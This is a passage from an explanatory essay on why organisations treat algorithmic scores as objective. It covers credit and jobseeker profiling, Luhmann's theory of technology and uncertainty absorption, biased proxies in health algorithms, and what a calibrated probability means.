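# Why algorithmic scores are treated as objective, and how they hide or add uncertainty in organisational decisions

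## What an algorithmic score is and what calling it objective can mean

An algorithmic score is a number, rank or band that a computer procedure assigns to a person or case, for use in a decision. Lenders score applicants on their chance of repaying, and public employment services score jobseekers on their prospects of work. Wagner (2019) also cites motor insurance premiums based on drivers' recorded behaviour and the allocation of French university places. Organisations often treat a score as a neutral fact about the person, although people chose the data behind it, the outcome it predicts and the threshold at which it affects a decision. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described technology in general as a functioning simplification, a reduced set of causes and effects that works reliably because it is isolated from the rest of the world. He did not write about present-day scoring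 systems, but his description could easily apply to them.

The legal scholar Nathan Genicot (2025) describes in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* how a lender typically builds a credit score. The lender collects records of past borrowers and divides them into those who repaid and those who did not. It then looks for the traits that separate the two groups and weights each trait by how closely it is associated with repayment. The lender applies those weights to a new applicant's traits to calculate a score. To reach a decision, it must still choose a threshold above which an applicant counts as creditworthy.

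### Scoring before machine learning

Most of the early history is about American consumer credit, and the sociologist Barbara Kiviat traces it in *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019). In the 1870s and 1880s, merchants who no longer knew their customers personally began to share lists of people who did not pay. Department stores later hired credit managers, who interviewed applicants and noted their dress and bearing. In the 1930s, the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and a few banks and finance companies began giving applicants points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood, and extended credit to anyone whose total passed a threshold. The designers chose these traits partly because they thought the traits showed moral fibre, so the points were to some extent credit managers' opinions, set down before anyone applied.

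In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, took instalment loans in good and bad standing from several dozen lenders and used discriminant analysis to find the combination of traits that best separated the two groups. The size of the down payment mattered more than income, and women were better risks than men. Academics found this interesting, but the industry mostly ignored it. In the late 1950s the firm Fair Isaac, whose FICO score now dominates American lending, pitched custom-made scorecards to 50 lenders and received one reply.

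Credit managers did not want to give up judging character, and their records were on paper. Computers removed the practical obstacle in the 1960s, and new laws then gave lenders a reason to use scoring. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 put extra restrictions on reports that drew on interviews. When Congress banned the use of race and sex in lending, the Federal Reserve distinguished "statistically sound" methods from all others, so a lender with a scorecard had an answer to accusations of discrimination. By the end of the decade, Fair Isaac's president told Congress, lenders used scoring in 20 to 30% of credit decisions. In 1995 Freddie Mac, the housing agency that buys mortgages from lenders, surprised Fair Isaac by announcing that it had written FICO scores into its standards, with 660 as the line between prime and subprime loans.

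### Four ways of making a score

Hand-built point systems are still in use. Since 2018 the Greek employment service, DYPA, has used a questionnaire of about 30 questions and fixed rules to sort jobseekers into five groups, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, a review of such tools in mostly rich countries. People decide how much each answer counts, and anyone with the rulebook can check the result.

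In a statistical model, people choose the form of the equation, and the weights are calculated from past cases. The designers of the Dutch Work Profiler started with 550 items that might bear on a person's chance of finding a job and cut them to 20.

With machine-learned models, people also specify less of the model's form in advance, and a program searches past cases for combinations of traits that predict the outcome. The Flemish service, VDAB, feeds more than 400 characteristics into a random forest, a method that pools the results of many decision trees. Such models can pick up patterns that a simpler equation misses, but they make it harder to see why a particular trait changed a particular person's score.

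To get a rating from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, someone writes the criteria in ordinary language and the model returns a number. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for instance, two small models graded texts from 0 to 100 on criteria including correctness, completeness and clarity, with a description for each twenty-point range. This method doesn't require records of past outcomes. A points table or a fitted equation always gives the same number for the same data, but a language model normally generates its words partly at random, so its number can change from one run to the next.

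Public employment services in Europe now routinely profile jobseekers. In a spring 2025 survey, 30 of 31 services reported using profiling tools to tailor plans for young people under the EU's Youth Guarantee, up from 17 of 28 two years earlier (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, *Trends in PES*, 2026). The report also counts 19 of 32 services that use AI in some form, including chatbots and document handling. The European Commission's news item on the report (2026) gives 63% and mentions only profiling or matching, so the report's own count is safer to use. Commercial scoring is harder to survey. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, says the full range of uses of consumer scores is unknown.

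### Advice and automatic action

The same score can inform a person's decision or trigger an action automatically. VDAB uses its score to decide which jobseekers counsellors should contact first, and counsellors decide what to do next. The Greek tool's score is used in both ways. Counsellors may move a jobseeker to another group, but the people it classes as most job-ready receive an automated action plan instead of counselling sessions. The counsellors' power to correct the tool matters less if they never see the jobseeker. According to the World Bank's *AI in public employment services*, over half of Greek jobseekers never meet a counsellor, and meetings may last less than 15 minutes.

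European law relies on this distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that other laws authorise. Genicot traces the rule back to GAMIN, a French scoring system from 1970 that used doctors' certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation to identify children at risk. It labelled children from the poorest families as at risk more often, and the label could lead to compulsory referral to special education. The outcry helped bring about a French ban on solely automated decisions in 1978.

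That rule depends on the word "solely", but an employee's signature on a decision does not show that the employee weighed the case. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that employees who receive algorithmic advice usually remain responsible for the decision, although they had no say in whether their employer bought the system. They must also decide faster than before.

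### An employment office with 1,000 jobseekers

Imagine an office with 1,000 registered jobseekers and fewer training places than people who might want one. A computer procedure gives each jobseeker a score, the estimated chance of finding work within six months. The office sorts the scores into three bands:

| Band | Score | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 35% | a long training course |
| Middle | 35% to just under 65% | a short course, if places remain |
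| High | 65% or more | job listings only |

Caseworkers see the band, and they may override it, that is, offer something other than what the band prescribes.

The office is invented, but its numbers are plausible. VDAB also predicts employment within six months, and it sets thresholds at 35%, 50% and 65%. It has an extra category, black, for people who can't be scored because data are missing, and it gives them top priority along with the lowest-scoring group. An office that hadn't planned for such people would still have to assign them to a group, and that choice would be a policy.

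The score in the example estimates whether someone will find work, but not how much a course would improve her chances. Real offices have the same gap. The two estimates can differ because a person with poor prospects may gain nothing from the course on offer. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024) argues that nobody has made a substantive case for treating the one kind of estimate as if it were the other.

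### What "objective" can mean

Suppose the head of this office defends the bands as objective. She might mean that the scores are accurate, in that they match what later happens to people. She might mean that they are consistent, so that two jobseekers with the same data get the same result. She might mean that they are free of personal judgement because they don't depend on a caseworker's impression, an ideal historians call mechanical objectivity. Or she might mean that they are impartial between groups and do not put women or immigrants, for example, at an unfair disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* similarly treats faithfulness to facts, freedom from values and absence of personal bias as separate conceptions, each with its own difficulties.

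It is easy to find scores that have one of these four properties but not another. In practice, though, people don't distinguish between the properties. American regulators presented credit scoring as both consistent and free of human prejudice, as though one implied the other.

**Accurate without being impartial.** Desiere and Struyven compared a prototype of the Flemish model with a rules-based alternative. The prototype was right in 66% of cases and the rules in 58%, but the prototype also discriminated more against jobseekers of foreign origin, the OECD reports. Nothing about this is paradoxical. If employers turn such applicants away, a faithful forecast of who gets hired will reproduce the pattern. (66% is also not very high. "More accurate" is a comparison, and it can be true of a model that often errs.)

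A score can be consistent without being accurate. American mortgage lenders relied heavily on credit scores in the early 2000s, but the scores failed to predict how the loans would perform. This could happen even if the arithmetic was correct. Kiviat notes that scoring works only as long as the future resembles the past, and house prices stopped following their past pattern. Consistency can even make an error worse. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish the "retail bias" of one official, which affects only that official's cases, from the "wholesale bias" of a system that treats everybody the same wrong way.

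A consistent score is not necessarily impartial either. As late as the early 1970s, lenders' points tables could include race, and Kiviat cites one that gave 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and 0 for being black. Any two clerks using that table would have given the same applicant the same total. Similarly, *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 language models on 541,000 judgements, found that models that consistently repeat their verdicts often have a severe position bias, meaning that the order of the answers affects the verdict.

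**A score can be free of personal judgement without being consistent.** In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's own most frequent score. Some of this variation came from a setting that deliberately allows randomness, but *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found low agreement between runs with identical prompts and settings. Newer models were steadier but often fell short of the usual standards of reliability. These experiments show that replacing an official with a model is not enough to make the result repeatable. They concern texts, not jobseekers, so they give no error rate for an employment office.

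A score can be impartial without being accurate. If the office assigned the bands by lottery, a jobseeker's sex or origin would not affect her chances of getting a course, but her band would carry no information about her prospects.

The four claims also call for different checks. Checking accuracy means comparing scores with what later happened, including whether predicted rates match observed rates, which is called calibration. Running the same case again is enough to check consistency. Checking impartiality means comparing groups, and somebody has to decide which groups and which comparison to use. Whether a score is free from personal judgement depends partly on which stage is examined. The scoring itself may be free from it, but a person chose the traits beforehand, and another may reinterpret the number afterwards. According to evidence Kiviat collects, lenders often look for an explanation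 for a middling or low score, and are more lenient with applicants who are punctual and polite.

### Complexity and uncertainty

Complexity means that there are more possibilities than anyone can consider. The Dutch designers, for example, started from 550 items. Even if each item had only two possible answers, no caseworker could think through all the combinations, let alone for hundreds of clients. Uncertainty means not knowing which possibility is true or will come true. Either can occur without the other. A coin toss is uncertain but hardly complex. In chess, the players can see the whole position, but there are still too many continuations to work through.

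For organisations, it helps to divide uncertainty further into uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about what the organisation will do. The first kind includes whether a jobseeker will find work by spring, whether a course would help her, and whether the local factory is about to close. The second includes whether the office will offer her a place on the course and whether another caseworker would have decided differently.

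A score can remove much of the uncertainty about what an organisation will do without reducing the uncertainty about what will happen afterwards. If the office applies its bands without overrides, a jobseeker who scores 34% can be sure of the long course but still does not know whether she will find work. Credit scoring had a similar effect. In the early 1970s, Bank of America took about a week to decide on a credit card application, as staff read it, pulled credit reports and sometimes telephoned employers. Scoring made such decisions faster and more uniform, so it became easier to predict what a lender would do, but not what borrowers would do in a falling housing market.

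Uncertainty about an office's own conduct is also easier to reduce than uncertainty about jobseekers' prospects. The office can settle most questions about its conduct by issuing a rule, but to learn more about jobseekers' prospects it usually has to collect more information about them. Employment agencies already hold large administrative datasets, as *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) notes, and their predictions typically improve with richer information about each person, not with more records.

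## Luhmann on technology as simplification and on how organisations settle uncertainty

An office that offers the long course to everyone who scores below 35%, without exception, has built a technology in Luhmann's sense, even if clerks work out the scores with pencil and paper. Luhmann was interested in how people fix which effect follows which cause, and cared little whether they did so with steel, electric current or office rules. He described this differently in two books.

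### A simplification that works

Luhmann's *Risk*, published in German in 1991, deals with harm that people can trace to somebody's decision. Kallinikos (2005), in *The order of technology*, takes from it a description of technology in two parts. Designers mark off a small area of the world and rebuild it as a simplified set of causes and effects. They also put a "protective cocoon" around that set, so that outside influences can't disturb it. Kallinikos calls this functional simplification and functional closure. (He finds the literal translation, "functioning simplification", awkward, although the German does suggest something that has to keep running.)

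One of his examples is the motorway, which has no crossings and is fenced to keep out cyclists and pedestrians. Because so little can happen on it, large numbers of cars can travel fast.

Kallinikos grants that this description comes from industry, where technologies harness physical causes, and he adapts it to software, which handles symbols. The simplification then consists of fixed steps for sorting and combining categories, and the closure consists largely of limits on what anyone may enter. A company that profiles its customers, for instance, breaks their buying and paying into steps, assigns these to categories it defined beforehand, and recombines them by rule.

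An employment score fits that description closely, although Kallinikos doesn't discuss one. The invented office records a few facts about each jobseeker and one outcome, whether they found work within six months. Its form accepts only listed answers. A caseworker may know that a woman's old employer is about to rehire, but if the form has no box for that information, the program can't use it.

People who use a system don't see what its designers left out. Demetis, in *Technology as an Observing System*, builds on Luhmann's remark that technology determines "what we observe and what we do not observe". A screen that lists a jobseeker's age, qualifications and months out of work doesn't show that the former employer's plans are missing.

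### Tight coupling

In *Organization and Decision* (2018, first published in German in 2000), Luhmann defines technology as "the tight coupling of causal elements". A coupling is tight if B always follows A, and loose if what follows A may vary with circumstances or judgement. A and B can be physical events, but A can also be a piece of information, such as an application to a public authority, and B the decision on it. His examples include timetables, airline reservation systems and price marking. He treats perfect tightness as a limiting case, so a process can be more or less technical depending on how reliably B follows A.

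Luhmann's definition of technology also covers skills that people perform automatically. A fluent reader turns letters into words without deciding to, and a practised driver changes gear in the same way. The definition does not cover understanding the text or choosing the route.

Functioning simplification concerns what designers leave out and keep out, while tight coupling concerns how firmly the remaining parts are connected. An organisation can simplify without coupling anything tightly. For example, a caseworker who sums up an hour's interview as "motivated" has discarded almost everything, but the interview didn't determine that word, since a colleague might have written "unrealistic". Coupling tightly without simplifying is much harder, because nobody can guarantee that B follows A if other factors can interfere.

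In *Technik und Kausalität*, Halfmann uses a text Luhmann published in 1995 to connect the definitions. Any event has endlessly many causes and effects. Luhmann calls these loose possible connections a medium, and a technology is a form that someone makes in it, as a foot makes a print in sand. Making the form takes selection (the simplification), shielding (the closure) and a stable link between the remaining parts (the tight coupling). For Halfmann, a technology is therefore people's expectation that B will follow A, built into an installation. This is risky from the start because people concentrate on the link they have fixed and lose sight of the others.

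### What organisations gain

For Luhmann, the main advantage of technology is that it reduces the need for consensus. If a thing works, people take this for granted and assume that everybody else does too. They can still disagree about ends, but they don't have to negotiate the means each time. Luhmann didn't apply this to scores, but it extends to them easily. Five caseworkers who would never agree on who most deserves training can all work with the bands. The office can fill its courses while they go on arguing about whether training should go to the people with the worst prospects. This helps explain how a score can come to count as a fact. Nobody has to persuade the caseworkers that it is correct, as long as they see that it runs and that their colleagues use it.

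Users only need to know what triggers the technology, not how it works, so an organisation can leave its operation to semi-skilled staff and keep experts for building it and finding faults. The organisation can also calculate in advance what the process will require. For example, an office that knows how many people fall into the low band can work out how many long courses to buy.

Luhmann adds that malfunctions are easy to notice. When a machine keeps stopping at the same point, engineers learn which part is weak and can look for a better one. This advantage applies only partly to scores. Staff will notice if the program crashes or returns a blank, but a wrong score looks the same as a right one. If a jobseeker in the low band takes the long course and then finds work, nobody can tell from her case whether the score underrated her or the course helped.

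In Luhmann's view, these advantages make hierarchies possible, because superiors can supervise, fund and correct work of this kind. Teaching and preaching are harder to manage this way. Superiors can inspect a school and send it circulars, but the result depends on what happens between the teacher and the class. Counselling jobseekers seems to be similar work. But once an office sorts jobseekers into bands by score, its head can ask how many low-band people each caseworker has placed on a course, which is a reason to want a score even if its forecasts are mediocre.

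### What they pay for it

Luhmann warns against confusing reliability with robustness. A reliable process gives the expected result under the conditions its designers allowed for, while a robust one keeps working when those conditions change. A technology works reliably because it responds to almost nothing outside itself, which also makes it risky.

Suppose an employment office's model was trained on data from years when the town's largest factory was hiring, and the factory then closes. The program still rates the dismissed welders' chances of finding work as good. It reports no error, because nothing inside the program has failed. American credit scores had the same weakness when house prices stopped following their earlier pattern.

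Technology helps an organisation learn, but mainly about faults it can fix by repairing or replacing a part. Luhmann remarks that even meticulous accounts usually don't show how to help a struggling firm.

Tight coupling also makes the effect follow at once, so staff may not have time to find and correct an error before it spreads. On Kallinikos's motorway, the same conditions that allow fast traffic turn a small disturbance into a long queue. Organisations respond by adding safety devices, but these are simplifications as well, since their designers can provide only for failures they have imagined. Luhmann made this point by rewriting the poet Hölderlin's line that where there is danger, rescue grows as well. In Luhmann's version, where there is control, risk grows as well. The employment office might add an alarm that goes off when fewer people find work than the model predicted. The alarm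 would catch a slump across the whole town but could miss one that hit only welders.

Luhmann therefore holds that an organisation must embed its tight couplings among loose ones. He admits that this sounds like a paradox, but an organisation can resolve it through particular decisions. It can introduce a technology and learn from the problems that come up where it needs more room for judgement. The caseworkers' right to override a band would be one such loose coupling.

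### Why automation creates further decisions

According to Luhmann, an organisation that automates decisions at the operational level has to make more decisions at other levels. Computers produce much new information and new ways of combining it, so people see alternatives where they had seen none and have to choose between them.

In the employment office, caseworkers used to choose whom to send on a course. With the bands they make fewer such choices, but somebody now has to decide whether to set the threshold at 30% or 35%, what to do when data are missing, and how often to refit the model. The head of the office can also see that one caseworker overrides the band in 30% of cases and another in 2%. She has to decide whether to do something about the difference, a question that could not have come up before the office had bands.

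Luhmann doesn't count the decisions, and it doesn't follow that the organisation makes more of them in total. An office may well replace a thousand small decisions with twenty that affect everybody.

### Passing on conclusions and leaving doubts behind

The term uncertainty absorption comes from *Organizations* (1958), by the American theorists James March and Herbert Simon. It describes the common practice of drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on only the conclusion. The recipient can't easily check it and has to rely on the sender. Large organisations could hardly function without this practice, since a director can't re-examine every invoice behind the annual accounts.

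Luhmann gave the idea a larger role. *Organization and Decision* has a chapter on uncertainty absorption, followed directly by one on decision premises, which are what an organisation takes as settled when it makes further decisions. He saw an organisation as decisions that lead to further decisions, rather than as a group of people. One department's conclusion can thus become a premise for the next department's decisions.

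Lukas (2022) argues in *Programmiertes Entscheiden* that Luhmann changed the meaning of Simon's concepts when he borrowed them. Simon studied how people actually decide and wanted to model their rules of thumb in a program, the General Problem Solver. Luhmann took legal decisions as his model. A bailiff who enforces a judgment doesn't hear the witnesses again, and the judgment binds him even if the judge had doubts.

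Luhmann also treated a decision as a communication rather than an act, a view Andersen develops in *The undecidability of decision*. Anyone who announces a decision also reveals that there were alternatives, which invites objections. *The Communicative Constitution of the World*, a chapter on Luhmann's theory, therefore calls decisions fragile events that provoke opposition and rejection. They probably become less fragile as other people build on them, because reopening a decision then means reopening whatever was built on it.

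The score of one jobseeker, invented like the office, can illustrate how doubts drop out along the way. She has been out of work for ten months, and the analyst's model puts her chance of finding work within six months at 33%. The analyst knows three things that this number doesn't show. A slightly different model, just as accurate overall, gives her 38%. The records used to build both models end before a large warehouse opened nearby. Neither model takes into account that she stopped working to nurse her father, who has since recovered. The analyst stores only the 33% in the database.

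The caseworker sees the word "low" and no number. He doesn't know that the jobseeker was two points short of the middle band, or that the other model would have put her there. He talks to her for fifteen minutes, finds no reason against a long course, and writes "needs long course" in her file. The score was only a forecast of whether she would find work, so her need for a long course is a new claim.

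At the end of the quarter, a manager counts the files and writes in her budget report that 240 jobseekers need a long course. She doesn't include how many of them were close to the threshold. The finance department buys 240 places at €3,000 each, and next year's planners use the €720,000 total as their starting point.

The analyst still has all the doubts, but the finance department has no reason to ask about them. This happened without anyone lying or being careless. The office has decided what to do, but the woman's prospects are as uncertain as before. Luhmann asked whether organisations should introduce computers to make information processing more controllable or to absorb uncertainty, and left the question open. A score could plausibly do both.

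### Where a score couples tightly and where it doesn't

Applying Luhmann's distinction between tight and loose coupling to a scoring system is an inference. Computing a score is tightly coupled when it uses a points table or a fitted equation, and more loosely coupled when it uses a language model whose ratings vary between runs. Acting on an advisory score is loosely coupled, since two people in the low band may get different offers from different caseworkers.

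Rules can tie actions more closely to scores, as with the Greek service's automated action plans. Milder rules might have a similar effect. If caseworkers must write a page of reasons for every override but nothing when they follow the band, busy ones have a strong incentive to follow it.

Habit can also tighten the link. A caseworker who has accepted the band forty times a day for a year may no longer see an alternative. Luhmann's definition of technology includes human conduct, so her click has then become part of the technology, like a practised driver's gear change, even if the decision is formally hers. Her click may keep the decision outside the European rule on solely automated decisions, but Luhmann's definition gives a reason to ask whether she still sees alternatives.

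The coupling can also loosen where managers want it tight. Luhmann notes that people can easily deviate from an office rule, so an organisation that wants its staff to behave like a technology needs supervision and sanctions. He also expects shortcuts and informal understandings to become more attractive as controls become more elaborate. For example, a caseworker who thinks a client deserves the long course could record the client's qualifications less generously. The program would turn data into scores as rigidly as before, but the caseworker would have regained some influence over the result.

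### Systems that learn

Kallinikos thought in 2005 that a theory of fixed connections still applies to systems that change their own rules as they receive data, because learning algorithms merely push the standardisation "one step back". The rules for handling cases may change, but a fixed procedure governs how they change. If the employment office refits its model every month, the weights change, but the designers have already fixed which records to use, which outcome to predict and how to measure error. Between refits, the weights stay fixed too, as they do in a points table.

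This remains sound as a point about how people build these systems, but it is less convincing about the advantages that tight coupling should bring. Kallinikos says that ordinary technologies remain open to inspection, at least potentially, because their designers reduced the number of factors. Esposito, in *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes*, argues that self-learning algorithms lose this advantage. In her view, no human observer, however competent, can follow their procedures, including the programmers. She doesn't mean that companies keep the algorithms secret or that users lack expertise, although both happen.

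Esposito draws on the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's concept of non-trivial machines. The output of such a machine depends on its internal state as well as on the input, and each input may change that state, so the machine can produce different outputs from the same input at different times. Even if its builder determined every step of its construction, an outside observer can't work out from its behaviour what it will do next.

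Esposito concludes that people should control such algorithms as communication partners, without having to understand them. People already deal with colleagues this way. They can't inspect a colleague's thoughts, but they can ask questions, compare the answers and object. A scoring office might try out made-up applicants and see how the scores change. Esposito doesn't claim that the algorithms understand anything. In her account, many of their recent successes came after programmers stopped trying to build machines that do.

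Controlling an algorithm also involves asking whether its results are desirable, even if it does exactly what its designers asked. Esposito gives the example of predictive policing. Police might correctly identify the people most likely to offend, concentrate on them, and end up with more crime overall. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that this could happen if those people respond less to policing than the people police now neglect.

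Von Foerster's concept fits some systems better than others. If an office trains a model once and then freezes it, the model's internal state no longer changes. The model may be too large for anyone to follow, but staff can run the same jobseeker's data twice, changing her age the second time, and see what happens to the score. Kallinikos's description suits this kind of model better, while Esposito's suits a model that keeps learning from the cases it handles.

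### Whether an algorithm's output is a decision

If organisations consist of decisions, it matters whether an algorithm's output counts as a decision. In *Die De-Organisation von Organisation?*, Grothe-Hammer cites the sociologist Stefanie Büchner (2018) for the view that, by definition, it does not. He accepts that an algorithm never chooses, because it either turns an input into a determined output or draws one at random. When it learns, it replaces one determined output with another. He thinks officials with a rulebook are different because they can break the rules and often do.

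He nevertheless calls the outputs decisions. For Luhmann, a decision is a communication that people understand as a choice between alternatives. An algorithm's output becomes a decision when somebody understands it this way, and the output could have been different with different inputs. People then look for someone to hold responsible. In 2015 Google Maps returned the White House, where Barack Obama was then living, for a racist search phrase. No Google employee had chosen the result, and outsiders had in effect trained the algorithm through what they entered online. Google still had to apologise, and switched off some functions of the service.

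Luhmann's wording supports both sides. His reference to information that always leads to a particular "decision" fits Grothe-Hammer's view, but he also counts human conduct as technology only as long as no decisions interrupt it, which supports Büchner.

Whether the employment office's program makes a decision depends largely on who is observing it. A jobseeker who gets a letter assigning her to a course will regard it as a decision and may appeal. The analyst who ran the program may say that it only calculated something. Grothe-Hammer's definition explains why the jobseeker complains to the office, whatever the analyst says. Büchner's has the advantage that anyone trying to find the decision must turn to the people who set the threshold and chose to use the score. The dispute matters less for advisory scores, since Grothe-Hammer is concerned with algorithms that replace human decision-makers.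 If a caseworker sees the band and then makes an offer, the offer is the decision and the band is one of its premises.

### Objections and replies

Researchers who use Luhmann's theory have trouble testing it. Besio and Pronzini (2010), who do such research themselves, concede in *Inside Organizations and Out* that it lacks a sound methodological orientation, and they propose principles for empirical work. Systems theorists have since studied particular organisations too. The journal issue that contains Lukas's article includes work on predictive policing, a university hospital, investment firms and a Brazilian court.

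Case studies can show that the concepts are useful for describing an organisation, but not what would count against the theory. Some parts of the theory could be tested. Researchers could count how often the same band leads to the same offer, and check whether this changes once managers demand reasons for overrides. They could also follow the analyst's caveats through an office's documents and see where they disappear. If the caveats reached the budget report intact, uncertainty absorption would explain little about that office. The definition of technology as tight coupling can't be tested in this way because it doesn't predict anything.

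Grundmann (1993), in *Kommunikation und technische Infrastruktur*, objects that Luhmann's theory tends to place technical artefacts outside society, although Luhmann recognises that modern societies can't function without them. The problem arises because Luhmann holds that society consists of communication. It matters for scores because caseworkers might act differently if their screens displayed "33%" instead of "low". Luhmann's partial answer is that technology can be apparatus in an organisation's surroundings, but also a form in which communication limits what may follow. A rule that low scores lead to long courses would be technology of the second kind. Demetis goes further and treats technology as a social system in its own right, alongside law and the economy.

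Kallinikos expects the objection that his account leaves out people and treats technology as determining what they do. He replies that simplification and closure are contexts people have constructed to serve particular goals and interests, and that neither causes anything on its own. He adds that if people could reinterpret a technology however they liked, there would be no point in studying it.

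Kallinikos mentions interests, but the theory explains little about whose interests prevail. Lowering the threshold from 35% to 30% would save the office money but take a course away from some jobseekers. Luhmann's concepts help explain how either number gets settled, but not who wanted it or who was strong enough to get it. Luhmann says that how far superiors control operational units is a matter for negotiation, or even power politics, but he doesn't pursue the point.

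Systems theorists can reply that Luhmann did consider the people harmed by decisions. *Risk* defines its subject as unexpected and harmful consequences that someone can attribute to a decision-maker. According to the summary on eapad.dk's web page *Niklas Luhmann*, he thought a gap was growing between those who take part in decisions and those who have no say but bear the consequences. The jobseeker with a score of 33% is in the second group.

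Esposito answers more generally that sociologists belong to the society they observe and have blind spots, so they can't use systems theory to say how society ought to be. They can still use it critically, by treating what seems normal as improbable and asking how it came about. This is a fair reason not to say who ought to gain from a score, but we can still find out who does. If the office lowers its threshold from 35% to 30%, anyone with access to the files can list the people who lose their course.

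## What is left out when a case becomes a number

Before the employment office can debate whether a threshold should be 35% or 30%, someone has to decide what to predict, which records to learn from and how to combine them. At each step the analyst discards information that a caseworker who sees only the score band can't recover. Luhmann's functioning simplification here consists of many small decisions, and most of them are sensible.

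### Choosing what to predict

An employment office wants to offer training to the people who need it, but its database doesn't record need. Its analyst has to use an outcome she can count, and she chooses whether a person found work within six months. She could have chosen whether they still had the job a year later, or what it paid. A man who gets three weeks of warehouse work in month five and then claims unemployment benefit again is a success by her measure, but a failure if she counts only people who still have the job a year later. Once she has chosen, his case is recorded as one or the other and no longer looks doubtful.

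She also needs a record of who found work. If the office only records when people stop claiming benefits, the ended claim becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. She will then wrongly count people who retired, moved away or gave up as having found work. This does little harm if such people are rare and evenly spread across groups, but if they cluster in one group, a model can predict the proxy very well and still misjudge that group.

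### Health costs in place of health

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use a commercial algorithm to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

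The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also indicated that Black patients were sicker. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and any accurate forecast of costs would reproduce that difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and that mistrust and discrimination also reduce how much care Black patients get.

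A simulation measured the effect by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the threshold were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

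| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted even the outcomes it was not built for reasonably well, so an analyst who compared only overall performance would have seen little reason to prefer one. But the choice of model almost doubled the proportion of Black patients.

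Cost was a defensible choice, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms on how well they predicted cost. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result, then worked with the researchers on an index that combined health with cost. The index reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%. People can repair a bad proxy, provided they have a better measure to check it against. Doctors at the hospital corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, but would have made up 29.2% if the programme had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

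### Choosing the records

The analyst at the employment office next decides which past jobseekers' records to use. Ten years of records give her more cases than two years would, but many come from a time when the labour market was different. The outcomes also depend partly on the help people got at the time. Suppose the office used to send people with few qualifications on a good course, and some found work because of it. The model will then overestimate similar people's chances of finding work in a year when they aren't offered the course.

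An analyst has to fit each life into the columns of a dataset. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, give an example from an American survey that has followed several thousand families since about 2000. At age nine, a girl they call Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother, and chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". When the researchers interviewed her years later, she described physical fights, and a mother who sometimes threw her out or called the police. In the data she looked the same as any child with a somewhat distant mother. The best available model predicted that her average grade at age 15 would be 2.71 on a scale from 1 to 4, but she reported 1.25.

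Analysts sometimes drop unusual facts on purpose. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, removed extremely rare traits from the same survey because they tended to produce chance correlations and make predictions worse. This is good practice, but it also makes a person's most unusual traits the least likely to affect the score.

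### Fitting the model

A common way to combine the remaining facts is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are facts about the person and the b's are weights. A computer calculates the weights that make the outcomes in the past records most probable. The sum z can be any number, and the formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

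Suppose the office's model uses only two facts, so that z = 0.2 + 0.3c − 0.12m, where c is 1 if the jobseeker has a vocational certificate and 0 otherwise, and m is the number of months out of work. The jobseeker from the earlier example has a certificate and has been out of work for ten months. Her z is −0.7, which gives a 33% chance of finding work. With nine months out of work, she would have scored 36% and been placed in the middle band.

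The weight of 0.12 is an estimate, and another year's records would have produced a slightly different one. With a weight of 0.10, she scores 38%, the figure from the analyst's second model. The formula also treats a month out of work the same way for a nurse as for a welder. The analyst could estimate a separate weight for each occupation, but each estimate would then be based on fewer people. The database stores only one percentage per person, without the uncertainty in the weight or the decision to treat all occupations alike.

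### What 30% means

Suppose that a well-calibrated model, one whose predicted rates match what happens, gives each of 200 jobseekers a 30% chance of finding work. About 60 of them will find work, but nobody can tell from the score which ones, because all 200 have the same score. If their outcomes are independent, the total will usually fall between 47 and 73. An event that affects many of them at once, such as the closure of the town's largest employer, could push it outside that range.

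The 30% is itself an estimate. If it rests on 50 past cases, 15 of whom found work, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) = 0.30 ± 0.13,

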